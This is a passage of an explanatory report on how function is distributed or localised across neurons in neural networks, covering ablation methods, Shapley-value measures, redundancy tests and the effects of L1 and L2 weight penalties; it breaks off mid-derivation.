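# Distributed and localised function in neural networks, and how L1 and L2 weight penalties change it

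## What does it mean for a function to be distributed or localised?

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small, similar computing elements called neurons. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the network can do a task, such as recognising a cat in a photograph. This ability is a function of the network. The function is distributed if performance depends on many neurons, and localised if it depends on a few.

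The number of neurons in a layer and the use of a penalty on large weights during training both affect whether function is distributed or localised. Published findings about these effects seem to disagree. In one experiment, penalties concentrated function in a few neurons, while in another, a penalty filled wide layers with copies of the same neurons. The findings are hard to reconcile partly because "distributed" has several meanings, and a network can be distributed in one sense but not in the others.

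### Neurons, weights and penalties

A neuron (or unit) multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. With inputs $x$, incoming weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$, the output of neuron $i$ is

$$h_i = \phi(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

A common choice for $\phi$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Neurons that receive the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the number of neurons $N$ is the layer's width. Each output computed from the layer is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations $h_i$, $y = \sum_i v_i h_i$, where the $v_i$ are the outgoing weights. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, one filter or channel counts as a neuron.

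Training starts from a loss $L(\theta)$, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs miss their targets when its weights are $\theta$. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving every weight a small step at a time. A weight penalty adds a cost for the weights themselves:

$$\text{L1:}\quad L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j| \qquad\qquad \text{L2:}\quad L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

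Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Two weights of 3 and −4 cost 7 units under L1 and 25 under L2. The two also shrink weights differently. With step size $\eta$, the L1 term takes the same amount, $\eta\lambda$, off the size of every non-zero weight at each step, however large or small the weight is. The L2 term takes off $2\eta\lambda\theta_j$, a fixed proportion:

$$\theta_j \leftarrow (1 - 2\eta\lambda)\,\theta_j - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

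This is why, under plain gradient descent, the L2 penalty is equivalent to weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. The two differ under Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Adam also rescales the penalty's part of the gradient, so the penalty no longer shrinks every weight by the same proportion, as weight decay does. How either penalty affects the spread of a function is harder to work out, because the penalty applies to weights, while the function belongs to the whole network.

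Experimenters use ablation to test whether a function depends on a particular neuron. They replace the neuron's output, usually with zero or with its average over a dataset, and measure what changes. The choice of replacement can matter a good deal. For example, a neuron that outputs 5 for every input carries no information about the input. Replacing its output with the average changes nothing, but replacing it with zero removes a constant that later layers may depend on.

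### Local and distributed codes

The contrast between local and distributed codes came into computing from the study of the brain. Around 1969, the cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT a made-up story about a neurosurgeon who cures a patient's obsession with his mother by removing the cells that respond only to her, whether in person or in pictures. The story gave rise to the term "grandmother cell", shorthand for the idea that one neuron stands for one concept. Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar a few years earlier, but the grandmother cell served mostly as a position to argue against. In 2005, researchers recording from epilepsy patients found neurons that fired for pictures of one particular celebrity. They interpreted this as evidence of a sparse code, in which fairly few neurons respond to each concept, rather than one cell per person.

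In Lettvin's joke, the surgeon has to remove several thousand mother cells. Each cell is as localised as it could be in what it responds to, but the patient would not have noticed losing any one of them.

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, set out the distinction for artificial networks. In a local representation, one computing element represents each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps represent many entities. They granted that local codes are easier to build and understand, because the network's connections match the structure of the knowledge and a person can name each unit, but they argued for distributed codes because of the advantages these give the network.

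Distributed representations can help a network generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, changing the weights that lead out of the chimpanzee pattern also changes the effects of the gorilla pattern, so the network becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions too. With one unit per animal, the gorilla unit's connections stay the same unless the designer adds some further mechanism. When the facts are unrelated, the same overlap is unhelpful and is called interference. Distributed representations also let a network add new concepts without spare units. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that even one unit connects to a particular set of six others is about one in a million, so the network is very unlikely to contain a free unit with the right connections.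 Creating a new pattern over the existing units requires only small changes to many weights.

Then there is efficiency. Take $n$ units that must record the position of a point in a space of $k$ dimensions. If each unit covers its own small zone, with no overlap, accuracy grows only as the $k$th root of $n$. If the zones are large and overlapping, with radius $r$, Hinton and colleagues showed that accuracy goes as

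$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}.$$

A larger radius makes each active unit less precise but the combination of active units more precise. In six dimensions, doubling the radius improves accuracy by a factor of 32. This method, called coarse coding, works only when few points are present at once and neighbouring points ought to have similar effects on the rest of the network.

The most important advantage here is that distributed networks fail gradually when damaged. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to link 20 three-letter words to arbitrary meanings through 20 intermediate units, each involved in many words. After long training, it produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. In 10,000 tests with one intermediate unit removed, it made 140 errors (1.4%), spread over several words, and 83 of those errors were exactly the meaning of another word. Removing a unit from a network with one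 unit per word would have lost one word completely, causing errors in 5% of tests if every word came up equally often.

That result is real but narrow, because the network was tiny, only one unit was removed at a time, and connections among the meaning units helped to clean up faulty patterns. The chapter also argued that representations can be "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A brain could have separate modules for separate kinds of thing, with a distributed code inside each module, so evidence that brain functions have locations did not count against distributed codes.

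### When either neuron suffices, and when both are required

Gradual failure does not follow from spreading a function out. Two neurons are enough to show it.

One network can spread a function over its neurons just as evenly as another, yet stop working when it loses a neuron while the other does not. Suppose neurons A and B each output 1 when a picture contains a cat and 0 when it does not, and a later unit outputs "cat" when A + B exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, either neuron is enough, so the unit still works without A. If the threshold is 1.5, both neurons are needed, so without A the unit never outputs "cat". The two networks differ only in this threshold, so a measure of how evenly the neurons contribute would give both the same score.

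Ablating one neuron at a time is misleading in both cases. When either neuron is enough, ablating just one changes nothing, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither has anything to do with cats. When both are required, ablating either one destroys the function completely, so each neuron appears to perform it alone. Ablating the pair together would correct the first mistake, but a layer of a thousand neurons has about half a million pairs to try.

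More generally, suppose a function works as long as any $k$ of its $n$ neurons remain. It then tolerates the loss of $n - k$ neurons, which is $n - 1$ when one neuron is enough and zero when all are needed. The number of neurons that take part therefore does not determine how many the network can spare. Redundancy, the presence of neurons whose work others could do, concerns the number it can spare.

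The 1986 chapter already contained a version of this contrast. In one design for reading words, each intermediate unit responds to a whole set of words and sends input to every feature of meaning that occurs in any of them. A feature switches on only if every active intermediate unit supports it. If a single connection is missing, a correct feature falls short of its threshold and the design fails. Hinton and colleagues therefore described an alternative, which they credited to V. Dobson, in which each intermediate unit vetoes the features that none of its words has. A wrong feature now needs only one veto to stay off, so the network can afford to lose a veto if others remain. If a fraction $p$ of words have a given feature, each intermediate unit covers $w$ words, and $u$ units are active, a wrong feature escapes every veto with probability

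$$f = \left(1 - (1-p)^{w-1}\right)^u.$$

With $p$ = 1%, $w$ = 40 and $u$ = 10, that is about 1 in 78,000. Removing one veto raises it to about 1 in 25,000, which is about three times as high but still negligible. The two designs use the same units with the same patterns of activity, and differ only in how the next layer combines them.

Saying that a function is distributed can mean three things: that many neurons respond to a concept, that the function needs many neurons, or that many neurons could each perform it. Recordings of activity can establish only the first. Far more neurons can respond than are needed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B processed a text, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A count of active neurons is therefore a poor measure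 of how many a function depends on. The result does not show that 92% of the neurons could be deleted permanently, since a neuron that is weak on one text may be strong on the next.

The remaining two claims are harder to tell apart in a real model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that many neurons usually had to be changed before a language model got a fact wrong. This is evidence against every neuron being required, because changing one would then have been enough. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact rather than the fact itself, so the result doesn't show that they were copies.

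### Composition, superposition and directions

A further ambiguity concerns the codes themselves. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, argued that the term covers two strategies, composition and superposition, that compete with each other. He took his examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who had arranged several codes for coloured shapes along a line from local to distributed. With four colours and four shapes there are 16 coloured shapes to represent, and the codes compare like this:

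| Code | Neurons needed | Effect of losing one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Local: one neuron for each coloured shape | 16 | One coloured shape goes missing |
| Compositional: one neuron for each colour and each shape | 8 | One colour or one shape goes missing from every combination |
| Dense: each coloured shape is a different on/off pattern | 4 | Every coloured shape becomes indistinguishable from one other |

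The compositional code represents a green square by activating the "green" neuron and the "square" neuron together. The representation is distributed because independent features combine, and a later layer that has learned something about green things can apply it whatever their shape. The dense code, which represents 16 unrelated items with overlapping patterns across four neurons, is an extreme case of superposition. It uses fewer neurons, but a later neuron cannot pick out most colours or shapes with a weighted sum.

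Olah explained the conflict by counting patterns. A layer of $m$ on/off neurons has $2^m$ possible patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so at most $m$ such features fit. If features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so the number that fit grows exponentially with $m$. A distributed code therefore need not have all the advantages usually credited to such codes. Composition lets a network generalise to new combinations of features, while superposition lets it represent more features than it has neurons. A code can mix the two when only a few features are present at a time, because the unused combinations leave room for extra features.

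The last column of the table is not part of Olah's argument, but it is directly relevant to damage. The dense code is usually considered the most distributed of the three, yet it has no redundancy. It uses all 16 patterns, so losing a neuron leaves only eight, and later layers cannot recover the lost distinctions.

Researchers disagree about how much trained networks rely on superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed it as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that this explanation was wrong for the image model in which researchers had first described the cat-and-car neuron. He also estimated from a preliminary audit that about 90% of the "neuron poles" (a neuron's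 positive or negative activations, taken separately) in one language model have a single main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The answer matters a great deal to people who want to interpret networks neuron by neuron, but it would tell us less about redundancy, because a layer in which every neuron has exactly one job could still have one neuron or fifty for each job.

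A function can also be distributed over several neurons but localised to one direction in activation space. The outputs of a layer with $N$ neurons can be treated as a point in an $N$-dimensional space, where each neuron is one axis but a feature can lie along any direction. Suppose a feature of strength $s$ makes neuron A output $0.6s$ and neuron B output $0.8s$, and the next layer computes $0.6A + 0.8B$, which gives back $s$. Ablating A leaves $0.64s$, and ablating B leaves $0.36s$. Removing the part of the activity that lies along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ reduces the result to zero.

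Neurons can become polysemantic in this way without any superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that features may lie at right angles to each other and still not line up with the neurons. Some evidence suggests that directions are a better unit of analysis than neurons in image models. *Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared single neurons with directions extracted from the same layers of ResNet50, an image classifier. For each image, the study set either the most active neuron or the most active direction to zero and recorded how far the classifier's score fell. The score fell further for directions, probably in part because removing a direction alters every neuron that contributes to it.

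Olah set this kind of spread aside as trivial because rotating the axes of the space turns it back into a local code. That is fair for his purposes, but the axes matter for damage and for weight penalties. Damage removes neurons rather than directions, and a feature spread evenly over 100 neurons in this way loses only 1% of its signal when one of them fails. In the example, the squares of the outgoing weights add up to 1, as they would if a single neuron carried the whole feature with a weight of 1, but their absolute values add up to 1.4. Spreading the feature therefore increases the L1 penalty but not the L2 penalty.

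## How is the spread of function measured?

Researchers measure the spread of a function in two main ways. They switch neurons off and see how far performance falls, or they run the network normally and calculate how well the activity of some neurons predicts the activity of the rest. Only switching neurons off accounts for how later layers use them.

### Removing one neuron at a time

Single-neuron ablation disables one neuron at a time, restoring each before disabling the next. A layer of $N$ neurons needs only $N + 1$ runs, including one of the intact network, so this is a common first step. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) gives the usual interpretation that a neuron is causally important for a task if performance falls significantly without it.

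A large drop means that the intact network depended on the neuron. A drop of zero is harder to interpret, because the neuron may be idle or other neurons may be making up for its loss. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an early example, in which Michel and colleagues removed each of the 144 attention heads in the language model BERT, one at a time, and found that most contributed very little. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between words. From that result alone, we cannot tell whether most heads were useless or whether other heads made up for each one removed.

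The two cat detectors from the previous section illustrate this problem. A network scores 1 if it detects cats and 0 if it never does. With a threshold of 0.5, either neuron is enough, so setting A to zero doesn't lower the score. With a threshold of 1.5, the network needs both neurons, so setting A to zero lowers the score by 1. The same is true of B, so the drops add up to 0 in the first network and 2 in the second, although the function is worth 1 in both.

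### Zero or average?

Those results depend on replacing A's output with zero. Suppose instead that the experimenter uses A's average output, and that 60% of the test pictures contain a cat, so the average is 0.6. The results are then reversed:

| Replacement for A | Either neuron suffices (threshold 0.5) | Network needs both (threshold 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No errors | Misses every cat |
| Average (0.6) | Reports a cat in every picture | No errors |
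| Best constant | No errors | No errors |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In the network that needs both neurons, B already carries all the information about cats, and A only helps the sum reach the threshold, so replacing A's output with a constant 0.6 works well enough.

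The last row of the table is optimal ablation, another option described in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. It starts from the average and uses gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage. Here it finds a harmless constant for both networks, because A carries no information that B lacks. Optimal ablation is therefore a good way to test whether a neuron carries unique information, but not whether the network would still work without that neuron.

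The usual argument for mean ablation is that a component may never take the value zero in normal use. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* makes this argument, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, warns that zero ablation often gives noisy results for this reason. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 don't consistently support that warning.

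In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared zero ablation and mean ablation in seven models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1% of units (elements of each layer's output) whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. They then ablated those units and tested whether the model still preferred the correct sentences. In five models, the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. But average activations in those models were around 0.0001 or less, so both methods inserted almost the same number. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activations were often well away from zero.

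Mean ablation was also worse at distinguishing the selected units from random ones. Under zero ablation, removing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. Under mean ablation, the figures were 7.88% and 5.82%. This may be because the averages came from the last words of grammatical sentences and could be a poor substitute elsewhere in a sentence. *Thinking Sparks!* also reports that, in preliminary experiments, mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of attention heads.

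Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, ablated neurons in models that score chatbot responses. The variance in accuracy was larger under mean ablation than under zero ablation in 17 of 18 comparisons, so they chose zero ablation, though a stable measurement can still be misleading.

The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ablated the 0.1% of neurons most important for a task. They got similar results whether they replaced each neuron's activation with zero, its average, or its activation on an altered version of the same problem. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero ablation and found that their conclusions also held under mean ablation.

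Setting a neuron's output to zero is the better default for studying damage, because a dead neuron sends nothing to the next layer. Zero is also a normal output for a ReLU neuron, but if many neurons are zeroed at once, the layer may be in a state that never occurs in normal use.

### Removing many neurons: ablation curves

An ablation curve plots performance against the fraction of neurons removed. The experimenter can remove neurons at random (random removal) or rank them by some measure of importance and remove them in that order (targeted removal).

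In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) removed neurons at random to measure what they called prunable units. A set of neurons is prunable if the network computes almost the same function without it. This is stricter than requiring the same accuracy, because a damaged network could still score 90% but make its mistakes on different images. Casper and colleagues therefore counted how many test images the network labelled the same way as before, whether or not the label was correct.

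Finding the largest prunable set is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for a large network. Casper and colleagues instead removed random sets of increasing size and estimated the fraction of neurons they could remove before 20% of the labels changed. They did this three times and kept the most favourable result. The trends were similar when they allowed more labels to change, up to 50%.

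In convolutional layers, every position in a filter's output was treated as a separate unit. Removing half of these units at random leaves every filter working over about half the image. This is probably gentler than removing half of the filters, so results from the two methods are not directly comparable.

Random removal can also hide a weak point. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and the function needs all of a particular 20. Removing 10 neurons at random leaves the function intact about 34% of the time, because all 10 may come from the other 180. Deliberately removing any one of the 20 destroys it.

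Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, ran two targeted tests on a 200-neuron layer. One removed the 40 neurons that contributed most, and the other removed the 160 that contributed least. Together the tests are more informative than either alone. If the top 40 do all the work, the first test destroys the function and the second does no harm. If all 200 neurons are interchangeable and the function needs any $k$ of them, the outcome depends on $k$:

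| Neurons needed | Top 40 removed (160 remain) | Bottom 160 removed (40 remain) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or fewer | Works | Works |
| 41 to 160 | Works | Fails |
| More than 160 | Fails | Fails |

A targeted test also needs a random control, because removing any large set of neurons does some harm. Li and Subramani drew their control from outside the target set and matched it in size and in the types of component it contained. They then calculated

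$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the target set}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

The measured spread of function depends on how many units the experimenter removes. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed the top 0.5% of units, accuracy fell by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for a random 0.5%. At 5% of units, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%. An experimenter who tested only the larger amount could easily conclude that the grammar units mattered little more than random ones. Plotting accuracy against the full range of removal amounts avoids this mistake.

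Targeted removal also depends on how accurately the neurons are ranked. If two neurons are perfect copies, removing either one changes nothing, so single-neuron ablation would rank both at the bottom and a targeted test based on that ranking would remove them last. Faster methods estimate importance from the network's gradients, but they often disagree. Li and Subramani used two such methods to pick the important neurons for the same task, and on average only 16% of the neurons picked by either method were picked by both.

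### Shapley values

The Shapley value deals with some of these problems by testing each neuron's effect with many different sets of other neurons damaged. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes an earlier application to neurons, Ghorbani and Zou's Neuron Shapley, which also accounts for neurons that improve performance only together.

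Dixit and colleagues treated the neurons as the players and the network's accuracy as the winnings. The calculation is easiest to picture as follows. Set every neuron in the layer to zero, then switch them on one at a time in some order, measuring accuracy after each. A neuron's marginal contribution is the change in accuracy when it comes on. Its Shapley value $c_i$ is the average of this change over every possible order:

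$$c_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{R}\Big[V\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - V\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big].$$

Here $V(S)$ is the accuracy when only the neurons in $S$ are working, and $S_i(R)$ is the set of neurons that are switched on before neuron $i$ in the order $R$.

The Shapley value is the only measure that meets four conditions:

- The values add up to the total gain from having the whole layer on.
- Neurons that contribute equally to every set of other neurons get equal values.
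- A neuron that never changes anything gets zero.
- If two scores are added together, each neuron's values for them add too.

Single-neuron ablation measures only one of the cases averaged in the Shapley value, the one in which the neuron is switched on last. In a layer of 200 neurons, that case has a weight of 1 in 200. The neuron's average effect when 100 others are off has the same weight, so the Shapley value combines the neuron's role in the intact network with its role in heavily damaged versions.

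Nobody can try every order, because the number of possible orders for 200 neurons is 375 digits long. Dixit and colleagues sampled orders at random, which gives the right answer on average. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving it takes four times as many. Even with sampling, scoring 256 components of a large language model with 1,000 orders took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

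### The index D and the effective number of neurons

Dixit and colleagues turned a layer's Shapley values into one number, the index of distributed computation, or $D$. First, they square each contribution $c_i$. Next, they divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j^2}.$$

They then take the entropy of these shares, which is higher when the shares are more even, and divide it by its largest possible value:

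$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i, \qquad D = \frac{H}{\log N}.$$

If one neuron does everything, $D$ is 0. If all $N$ neurons contribute equally, $D$ is 1.

Dividing by $\log N$ is meant to make layers of different widths comparable, but it can mislead. Suppose 20 neurons contribute equally and all the others contribute nothing. The entropy is $\log 20$ whatever the width, so

$$D_{50} = \frac{\log 20}{\log 50} \approx 0.77, \qquad D_{200} = \frac{\log 20}{\log 200} \approx 0.57.$$

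The wide layer has as many working neurons as the narrow one. $D$ is lower only because the wide layer has 150 more idle neurons. A fall in $D$ with width, such as the one Dixit and colleagues found in their trained networks, therefore does not necessarily mean that fewer neurons are working.

The correction is to undo the division and the logarithm:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N^D = e^H \quad \text{(with natural logarithms)}.$$

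This is the effective number of neurons, the number of equally contributing neurons that would give the same entropy. It is 20 for both layers in the example. The calculation is this report's, not Dixit and colleagues', although ecologists use the same formula to count the effective number of species in a habitat. The effective number can rise while $D$ falls. If $D$ had dropped from 0.77 at width 50 to 0.65 at width 200, the effective number would have risen from about 20 to about 31.

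The effective number otherwise has the same weaknesses as $D$. Squaring gives large contributions far more weight than small ones. Suppose one neuron contributes 0.5 to accuracy and 50 others contribute 0.01 each. Those 50 neurons together provide half of the total, but the effective number is about 1.2. Without squaring, it would be about 14. Squaring also removes the sign, so a neuron that lowers accuracy counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

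Sampling error can instead raise the effective number. In the layer of 200 with 20 working neurons, if each of the 180 idle neurons gets a false score one-tenth as large as a real one, the effective number rises from 20 to about 32. Experimenters therefore need to sample enough orders to bring the idle neurons' scores close to zero, especially in wide layers.

### Why D cannot predict robustness

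A more serious limit is that Shapley values can't distinguish a cat detector in which either neuron suffices from one that needs both. When either suffices, the first neuron turned on adds 1 and the second adds 0, and the reverse happens when both are needed. Each neuron comes first in one of the two possible orders and second in the other, so its Shapley value is one half in both networks.

| Measure | Either neuron suffices | Network needs both |
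|---|---|---|
| Drop when A alone is set to zero | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each neuron | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $D$ | 1 | 1 |
| Effective number of neurons | 2 | 2 |

In a layer of any size, if a function works whenever any $k$ of $n$ interchangeable neurons remain, the neurons have equal Shapley values. These values add up to the total, so each neuron gets $1/n$ of it, whatever $k$ is. The layer therefore has a $D$ of 1 whether it can lose all but one of its neurons or none of them, so $D$ alone cannot predict robustness.

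This also affects how we should interpret $D$. Dixit and colleagues describe it as reflecting how many neurons must cooperate to recognise a given digit, but 50 neurons that duplicate one another, and so never need to cooperate, would get the same score as 50 that must all work together. They acknowledge the general problem that individual contributions cannot reveal when one neuron depends on another or duplicates its function, and they suggest analysing pairs of neurons as well.

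Pairs do separate the two cat detectors. The interaction between A and B is what they achieve together minus what each achieves alone:

$$I_{AB} = V(\{A,B\}) - V(\{A\}) - V(\{B\}) + V(\varnothing).$$

The interaction between two neurons is −1 when either suffices and +1 when the network needs both. It weakens as the number of copies grows, because a third copy can make up for the loss of the first two. Averaged over all orders, the interaction between two of $n$ perfect copies is $-1/(n-1)$, or about −0.02 when there are 50. A layer full of copies would have many tiny interactions that sampling error could easily obscure.

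When the effective number is low, removing a small share of the neurons can destroy the function. For example, if 180 of 200 neurons have a Shapley value of exactly zero, and no neuron ever makes performance worse, then those 180 can do nothing without the other 20, so removing the 20 is sure to destroy the function. Only ablation can show whether the function would survive losing five of the 20.

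### Counting redundant neurons with principal component analysis

The remaining methods test for duplicated information in the activations. Casper and colleagues called a unit redundant if its activity is a linear combination (a sum of fixed multiples) of the activities of other units in the same layer. "Linearly redundant" is a clearer term, because this definition is narrower than the general sense of redundancy, in which a network has more neurons than it needs.

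To count these units, Casper and colleagues recorded every neuron's activity across the test images and applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in activation space along which the activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that explains the most remaining variation, and so on. They counted the directions needed to explain 95% of the variation. If 30 directions are enough for a layer of 100 neurons, 70 neurons count as linearly redundant. They treated each filter as one unit for this measurement, unlike in their ablation tests.

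PCA can find overlaps that comparing neurons in pairs would miss. If neuron C always equals A + B, and A and B are independent with equal variance, C has a correlation of only 0.71 with either one. But PCA shows that the three neurons' activity varies in only two directions.

Linearly redundant neurons are not always safe to remove. In the cat detectors, A and B have identical activity, so PCA counts one of them as redundant in both networks. B is redundant in the sense that a designer could delete it and double A's outgoing weight. But if B is deleted without changing A's weight, the network that needs both neurons stops working.

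Casper and colleagues proved by construction that prunable units differ from linearly redundant ones. They took a layer with activity $u$ and outgoing weights $\theta$, then doubled its width in three ways that leave the output unchanged. In the second, the new neurons have activity $v$, which is unrelated to $u$.

| Activity of the doubled layer | Outgoing weights | More prunable units? | More linearly redundant units? |
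|---|---|---|---|
| $[u, u]$ | $[\theta, 0]$ | Yes | Yes |
| $[u, v]$ | $[\theta, 0]$ | Yes | No |
| $[u, u]$ | $[\tfrac12(\theta + b), \tfrac12(\theta - b)]$, with $b$ large | No | Yes |

In the third case, if $\theta$ is 1 and $b$ is 99, the two copies have outgoing weights of 50 and −49. Together they send $u$ to the next layer, but removing the second copy leaves $50u$. The network therefore needs both neurons, even though they are perfect duplicates. Trained image classifiers also showed a trade-off between prunability and linear redundancy. Changing only the variance of the starting weights gave some networks more prunable units and others more linearly redundant ones.

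Another weakness of PCA is that it measures variation rather than importance, so a direction that varies little can fall into the ignored 5% even if the next layer depends on it. The count can also be very sensitive to noise. If 100 neurons each carry the same signal, with a variance of 1, plus independent noise with a variance of 0.04, one direction explains more than 95% of the variation, so PCA counts 99 neurons as redundant. If the noise has a variance of 0.1, reaching 95% takes 45 directions and the count drops to 55. Casper and colleagues found similar trends when they left up to 15% of the variation unexplained, which supports their trends more than it supports any single count.

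### Rebuilding a layer from some of its neurons

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, developed a test that handles noise better. They picked $w$ neurons at random from the last hidden layer of a network, which has $W$ neurons in total, and tried to predict the activity of the whole layer from this subset:

$$\hat{x}^{(W)} = A\,x^{(w)}.$$

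Here $x^{(w)}$ is the activity of the subset, $\hat{x}^{(W)}$ is the predicted activity of the full layer, and $A$ is a $W \times w$ matrix chosen to minimise the squared error. Doimo and colleagues measured the prediction's quality with $R^2$, the share of the layer's variation that the prediction explains. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the subset predicts the layer perfectly.

Doimo and colleagues then averaged the size of the correlations between different neurons' remaining errors. If the subset contains no information about wheels, its predictions for all the wheel-sensitive neurons will be wrong on the same pictures, so the errors will be correlated. If the subset lacks only each neuron's private noise, the errors will be uncorrelated. A high $R^2$ with a low error correlation therefore suggests that the subset is a copy of the whole layer up to independent noise, which is what they found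 for large enough subsets of some wide networks.

The error correlations are an important check because $R^2$ gives more weight to neurons whose activity varies more. A feature that accounts for 1% of the variation could be missing entirely and $R^2$ could still be 0.99. The test also detects only linear relationships, so it would miss, for example, a neuron whose activity is the product of two others.

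A network may still need a neuron whose activity can be predicted from the subset, because the table $A$ used for the prediction is fitted afterwards and is not part of the network. Doimo and colleagues therefore also set every neuron outside the subset to zero and measured the network's errors without retraining, using 500 random subsets of each size. This test would distinguish the two cat detectors. Neuron A predicts neuron B perfectly in both, but only the network in which either neuron suffices would still work with one of them set to zero.

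The zeroing test may reduce accuracy less in a classifier's last layer than in earlier layers. Keeping 50 of 500 copies cuts the signal to the outputs by about 90%. But the classifier chooses the label with the highest score, and shrinking every score by the same proportion doesn't change which is highest, as long as the biases are small. Earlier layers feed neurons that have thresholds, so the same loss of signal could stop those neurons from firing, as it does in the cat detector that needs both neurons.

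## What do L1 and L2 penalties reward in theory?

In linear regression, an L2 penalty shares weight among inputs that carry the same information, while an L1 penalty tends to pick a few of them. When an L2 penalty covers both the incoming and outgoing weights of ReLU neurons, it acts much more like L1 does in regression, so we can't assume that L2 spreads a function across neurons and L1 concentrates it.

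### Linear regression

Suppose a linear model predicts $y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, the two inputs are always equal, and the right answer is $y = x_1$. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The L2 penalty is 1 if one input has all the weight and 0.5 if each input has a weight of 0.5, so L2 favours sharing the weight equally. The L1 penalty is 1 in both cases.

If one input is even slightly more useful than the other, the L1 penalty favours using that input alone. If $x_2$ is always $0.9x_1$, it needs a weight of 1.11 to contribute as much as $x_1$ does with a weight of 1, so the solution with the smallest L1 penalty uses only $x_1$. The solution with the smallest L2 penalty still uses both, with weights of 0.55 on $x_1$ and 0.50 on $x_2$.

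L1 also removes weak inputs completely. Suppose the best weight for an input without a penalty is $b$, and the loss from using $\beta$ instead is $\tfrac12(\beta - b)^2$. The best weights with a penalty are

$$\text{L1:}\quad \beta = \operatorname{sign}(b)\max(|b| - \lambda,\, 0) \qquad\qquad \text{L2:}\quad \beta = \frac{b}{1 + 2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $b = 0.05$, L1 sets the weight to zero, while L2 shrinks it to 0.042. Statisticians call regression with an L1 penalty the lasso. In *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, Parhi and Nowak (2023) contrast the lasso with L2, which makes the weights of a linear model smaller but not sparse, because few of them become exactly zero.

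L1 and L2 penalties differ in how they treat small weights. Halving a small weight roughly halves its benefit and halves its L1 penalty, but cuts its L2 penalty to a quarter. L2 therefore always leaves a useful input with some weight, while L1 gives it none if its benefit is too small to outweigh the penalty.

### A neuron multiplies two weights

A neuron has weights on both sides, and its effect on the output depends on their product. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, analysed a very simple network in which this is easy to see. Each input $x_i$ has its own neuron, with one incoming weight $w_i$, one outgoing weight $v_i$ and no ReLU. Apart from a constant factor, the network computes

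$$y = \sum_i v_i w_i x_i,$$

which is linear regression with $\beta_i = v_i w_i$. The L2 penalty, however, applies to $v_i$ and $w_i$ separately, and

$$v_i^2 + w_i^2 = 2|v_i w_i| + \big(|v_i| - |w_i|\big)^2.$$

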